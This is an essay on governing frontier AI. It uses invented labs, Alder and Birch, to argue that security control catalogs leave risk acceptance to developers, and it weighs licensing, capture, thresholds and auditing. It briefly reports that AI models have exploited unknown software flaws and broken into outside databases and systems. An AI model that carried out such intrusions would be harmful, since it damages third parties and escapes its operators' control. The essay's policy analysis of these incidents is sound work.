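An operator's own risk tolerance can be too high for society, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. This holds even though there are good reasons to trust a developer's judgment. It knows its model better than anyone else does, and a disaster would expose it to lawsuits and lost customers. As an invented example, suppose that releasing a model would earn a developer $2 billion in profit, give customers another $1 billion in benefits beyond what they pay, and carry a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion, which exceeds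 the $3 billion of benefits, so the release is a bad bet for society. If the developer is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, so the release is a good bet for the company even if courts would make it pay out everything it has.

The same reasoning can make a company too cautious. If its profit were only $0.5 billion and its customers gained $10 billion, the company would hold back a model that was worth releasing. An outside decision-maker would therefore not always be stricter. A company sets its risk tolerance by its own gains and losses, and with frontier AI those can differ enormously from everyone else's. For an office email system the two are usually close enough that the unstated premise has caused little trouble.

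### Two labs

A thought experiment separates the parts of the argument. Two invented labs, Alder and Birch, undergo the same honest and competent audit.

Alder passes every control. It encrypts its weights, vets its staff, reviews its logs and patches its servers on time. But it releases a model that can guide an unskilled customer through a break-in at a hospital. Birch fails because its staff share passwords and nobody has patched its servers for a year. Yet its model is a chatbot that can do little more than answer elementary-school biology questions, so anyone who stole it would gain nothing.

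The auditors correctly measured how well each lab protects its systems, but a reader who wanted to know which model was dangerous would have drawn the wrong conclusion from both reports.

Supporters of extension can reasonably reply that Birch deserved to fail, because its customers' data is at risk and an intruder could use its servers to attack others. They can also call the example somewhat unfair, since tailoring could give Birch a shorter list of controls. They might add that Alder passed because of a gap that an overlay could fill.

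Suppose NIST adds the invented control on dangerous abilities and leaves the blanks open. Alder tests its model and finds that it can help with break-ins, though the result falls below the limit Alder set for itself. A senior official records the reasons, accepts the remaining risk and releases the model, and Alder passes again. The catalog no longer has a gap, but the outcome is the same because Alder still makes the decision.

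The example is just as awkward for supporters of new laws, because a law very different from a control catalog can still leave the release decision to Alder. Under SB 53, Alder could publish a safety framework with a lenient threshold, follow it faithfully and release the model lawfully. If Alder had trained the model with less computing power than the law's threshold, the framework wouldn't have to cover the model at all. Birch, meanwhile, could cross that threshold by training its weak chatbot inefficiently.

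### The case for new regimes

The argument for new regimes runs:

1. Severe harm from frontier AI would fall largely on outsiders.
2. The danger depends on what a model can do, which somebody has to test.
3. Control catalogs leave the acceptance of risk to the operator.
4. Outsiders must therefore set the limits and be able to stop a release.
5. Regulators can do this competently.

Anderljung and colleagues gave the best early statement of this case. Their paper had 24 authors from universities, policy groups, and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, not all of whom endorsed every claim. They identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, and abilities spread quickly. They proposed setting safety standards, letting regulators see what developers are doing, and creating some means of enforcement,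 possibly licenses.

Some critics doubt the first premise because the severe harms haven't happened. But the evidence for it is stronger than it was in 2023. Singer and colleagues point out in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that models have since exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases, so some hypothetical risks are now documented. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, and people can still reasonably disagree about the size of the danger. It is harder to dispute that third parties would bear it, since even these small incidents affected them.

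Premise 2 is right that somebody has to test models, but a list of a model's abilities doesn't settle how dangerous it is. Anderljung and colleagues themselves held that an ability should count as dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could do without the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and describe risks that don't come from any single model. A foreign state might steal a secret training method and build its own system. Or a company might own a capable agent that doesn't know how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Separate tests could find neither model dangerous, though the two might be dangerous together.

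Premise 3 describes how NIST designed its process, and a government doesn't have to keep that design. The US nuclear rule took most of its safeguards from NIST's catalog but removed the operator's freedom to accept the risk. So premise 3 is an argument against using a catalog unchanged, but only a weak argument against using one at all.

The step to premise 4 needs an extra reason, because outsiders can influence a company without the power to block anything. Courts can award damages, insurers can raise prices, and governments can refuse to buy. Anderljung and colleagues' reason is that punishment comes too late if nobody can undo the release. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its model LLaMA with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. Anderljung and colleagues also argue for rules that begin before release, and compare frontier AI development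 to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this whole strategy. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic measures meant for uncontrollable AI could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls attempts to stop the spread of AI brittle because they rely on one chokepoint. They prefer resilience, meaning defenses throughout society, and blame slow government for the lack of it. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to resort to measures that cost more and work less well. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that their case doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

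The two positions are more compatible than their advocates suggest. A competitor will often match a blocked model before long, as Google DeepMind matched OpenAI's GPT-3 in about seven months, so stopping a release mostly creates a delay. The delay is of little use if nobody patches software during it, but building resilience takes time, which the delay provides. The two sides mainly disagree about how much a few extra months would help and how much damage a government might do by trying to get them.

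Ball's essay protested that damage soon after the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ball complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval, and expected refusals until a standard existed. Developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months, so even short delays hurt them, and they learn how to adjust safeguards from public use. Ball also feared that only the already powerful would be able to use the best models. The prediction about refusals was too gloomy, since the government lifted both restrictions within weeks. But it did so through informal negotiations, as *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out, so the next developer still had no published rule to follow. The episode is a stronger argument for writing down the grounds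 for stopping a release than for having the power to stop one.

### Whether regulators can do the job

Premise 5 is the one opponents deny most often, and Anderljung and colleagues shared some of their worries. They warned that early rules could lock in bad ideas, that governments could abuse their regulatory power, and that licenses could entrench the largest companies. They thought only the riskiest activities warranted licensing, where other approaches looked inadequate, and didn't recommend it for the models of 2023.

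**Immature tests.** To clear a model, a regulator has to show that it lacks an ability, which is harder than showing that it has one. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a skeptic who would rather apply existing laws in each industry, finds it sensible in principle to require tests of a company's internal models before the company uses them to build successors, but asks who sets the criteria and who decides that a model is safe enough. Expertise is another problem. Ball, a former White House adviser, reported in June 2026 that nobody they knew in the administration had experience with frontier AI, and that officials had hired one such expert to run the government's testing center and fired them within days.

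This weakens the case for a regulator that makes fine judgments. But it doesn't favor extension, because an overlay that requires ability tests depends on the same immature tests and would only move the judgment from the regulator to a company with a financial interest in the answer.

**Aging thresholds.** Ball and Ramakrishnan made the best prediction in this literature when they argued in July 2025 that training compute was becoming a poor guide to danger. Their example was OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved mainly by learning to reason at length before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly used too little compute to fall under California's vetoed 2024 bill. Caputo (2025) similarly argued that rules built around a model's initial training would weaken as companies relied less on scaling up that stage. In December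 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had fallen below the states' threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies. A law might cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and address everything the developer does, including how it guards its secrets and whether it quietly drops an internal check. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs rarely change in that way after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one product at a time.

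They consider two objections to a spending test. The first is that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to avoid it. They reply that courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers, which the test would miss. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but say the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

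A law could instead define coverage by what a company's AI can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the government's AI testing center develop a definition that changes with the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. A spending test avoids this problem, so a law could use it to decide which companies to cover and use ability tests to decide what those companies must do.

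**Capture.** Regulators need technical knowledge that mostly sits inside the companies, and may come to see things as the companies do. Some people would accept this and give the industry a formal role in regulation. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers and draws its members from the industry. An article in Lawfare describes a version whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The article argues that careful design can limit both capture and stifling regulation.

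Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA enforces statutes and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. They cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC supervision. A version for AI would lack both a comparable body of law and an experienced supervisor. The comparison therefore supports adding an industry body to a regime more than replacing a regime with one.

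Ball proposes that government-certified private auditors check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Ball admits that this verifies only rules the companies wrote, but argues that the labs are best placed to write good ones and that auditors working inside them could develop common standards. That could plausibly improve the standards, but in the meantime Alder would earn its certificate. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will begin to designate such organizations, so there should be evidence before long on how independent they are.

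**Conflicting rules.** Governments can use different rules to count the computing that went into a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or used in a training run that failed and restarted, and they expected states to answer differently. California and New York count the same way because New York copied California's definitions, but the EU counts differently. A company can follow the strictest rule everywhere, at some cost, but conflicting deadlines and report formats also occupy the few people who understand the models.

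Good rules also do not guarantee that a regulator learns of incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository for Ruby software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first under the EU Act and has not said whether it reported the second. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, since the duty to report depends on the interpretation of a single definition.

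All this makes premise 5 false if it means that regulators can now judge reliably whether any given model is safe. But the argument only requires that regulators improve on a developer that decides alone. Officials can already require independent testing, check whether the company followed its own plan, and delay a release when the developer's own results cross a published limit. These tasks require access to the evidence and a legal right to act on it, but no more expertise than the developer has.

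The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, addresses this uncertainty. According to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), it recommended transparency, reporting of harmful events, adaptive thresholds, and a "trust but verify" approach. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) adds that the group drew on numerous case studies and wanted evidence-based legislation. Singer and colleagues (2026), who take up "trust but verify", say it responds to a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad policy by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. Under this approach, companies design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, and the government checks their claims.

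This is a sensible way to make regulators more competent, but it doesn't yet address premise 4, because a government that only verifies can't stop Alder. Such a government also learns only what the law makes companies report, and California's narrow definition of an incident would probably have excluded all four of Anthropic's intrusions. Singer and colleagues accept that more should follow SB 53, and want the state to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

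### A catalog written for frontier AI

Several positions combine the two approaches. Ee and colleagues proposed in 2023 that NIST or, failing that, an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum write a new catalog for the safety and security of frontier models, as detailed as SP 800-53. The catalog would help developers find safeguards they had missed and let others compare developers.

They suggested that developers build it by starting from the broad activities in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, and picking those that matter most for catastrophic risk, with help from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. These activities include setting limits on tolerable risk and checking them before each decision to proceed. Developers would then put several independent safeguards behind each activity. To foresee how people might misuse a model, for example,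 separate teams could work through different scenarios, and another group could attack their conclusions.

The insistence that safeguards be independent is the most valuable part. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs, one of which began to detonate. The fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the breakup of the plane defeated two more, and the last one held. An assessor who marked controls one by one would have credited the bomb with four safeguards, even though a single accident could disable three of them.

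Ee and colleagues also explained why they borrowed from cybersecurity and not from nuclear power. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails, reactors come in a few well-understood designs, and operators can shut a reactor down to a safe state, whereas AI systems change quickly, fail in many ways and face attackers who adapt. These are good reasons to borrow cybersecurity's methods, but they have no bearing on whether to create a regulator like the nuclear industry's, since an agency can license an activity that has no safe state.

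A new catalog would fix the missing controls, and its limits on risk would be better than Alder's if people outside the company helped write them. Much depends on who writes the catalog. Developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, so a catalog from the Forum would raise the capture problem again. Adopting a catalog would also be voluntary. Ee and colleagues seem aware of this, since they expected voluntary commitments to leave gaps for later legislation to fill.

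### A law that makes an overlay binding

A legislature could instead require developers to follow an overlay or the proposed catalog. This would spare it from writing technical rules, and companies and assessors would know what to expect. The legislature would still have to decide some questions that no overlay can settle.

One question is which version of the overlay applies. If the law copies the text, it can preserve outdated advice, as the US tax agency's security rules did with passwords. If the law points to whatever version is current, the agency that edits the overlay can change companies' legal duties by itself. A law could reasonably point to the version published on a specific date and require a public process to replace it on a fixed schedule.

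Another question is how to reward compliance. Ball suggests that governments could require certificates, buy only from certified companies, or give those companies some protection in lawsuits. Legal protection is risky if the certificate covers the wrong thing. Alder, for example, could use its perfect audit as a defense if the hospital sued. Any protection should therefore cover only the harms that the assessment examined.

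The most important choice is who accepts the remaining risk. The table shows how the two labs would fare under different answers.

| Arrangement | Alder: secure, dangerous model | Birch: insecure, harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary catalog | Passes and releases | Fails, and may tell nobody |
| Voluntary catalog with a control on ability tests | Finds the danger, accepts it and releases | Fails on security only |
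| Law that binds developers to that catalog but lets them accept risk | Same, though it must prove that it ran the tests | Faces penalties until it secures its servers |
| Law that also sets limits and lets a regulator stop a release | Has to wait, if the tests reveal the danger | Must secure its servers, but its model raises no alarm |

Only the last arrangement changes what happens to Alder, and only if the tests work. Making an overlay binding helps Birch's customers a good deal, but lawmakers could easily mistake it for a solution to the problem Alder presents.

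### An overlay now and a regime later

The last position is that existing powers and catalogs should be used until better ones are ready. The Institute for Law & AI says a full system for licensing frontier AI would probably need substantial new legislation, which may be years away, and that until then the government has to rely on powers it already has. Ee and colleagues likewise advised developers to use SP 800-53 for cybersecurity until a better catalog existed. Few people object to protecting model weights in the meantime, but it is harder to say whether a temporary overlay brings permanent law closer or makes it less likely.

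Anderljung and colleagues expect extending catalogs to help later regulation. Voluntary standards often become the foundation for regulation, because using them trains assessors, exposes impractical rules and gives lawmakers something to cite. For example, the nuclear regulator built its cybersecurity guide from a catalog that others had already tested. FedRAMP began as an executive program in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

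Ramzanali and Lenhart fear the opposite. They borrow the idea of technical debt, the shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline and that slow their work later. They argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they stretch old laws over new technologies. Each patch makes the next one harder, so they want Congress to create a new expert agency that would also deal with related problems such as data protection and market power. They mainly criticize improvised legal powers like the export controls of June 2026. An overlay that claims no legal force is a milder case, but it could still do harm if companies cited it as proof that nobody needs a law, or if Congress used it to justify overriding stricter state laws.

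Good voluntary guidance doesn't guarantee that a law written in a hurry will be good. American pipeline operators had only voluntary security guidelines until the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021. The guidelines may have removed the pressure to act, or there might have been no rule even without them. The regulator acted within weeks of the attack, but it had to rewrite its second order a year later.

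These cases suggest that an overlay makes a law easier to write but has little predictable effect on whether it passes. Crises seem to matter more. The 2003 blackout preceded binding rules for the power grid, and the Colonial attack preceded those for pipelines. The sample is tiny, though, and leaves out voluntary standards that never led to a law and that few people remember.

An interim overlay can still be written to reduce the risk of delay. NIST already asks that overlays in its repository state how long they remain in effect, so one for frontier AI could expire on a date that forces a review. It could list the decisions it leaves open, starting with who may accept a risk to the public. Developers that adopt it could publish which controls they failed and which risks they accepted, giving legislators a record of how companies act when they can decide for themselves.
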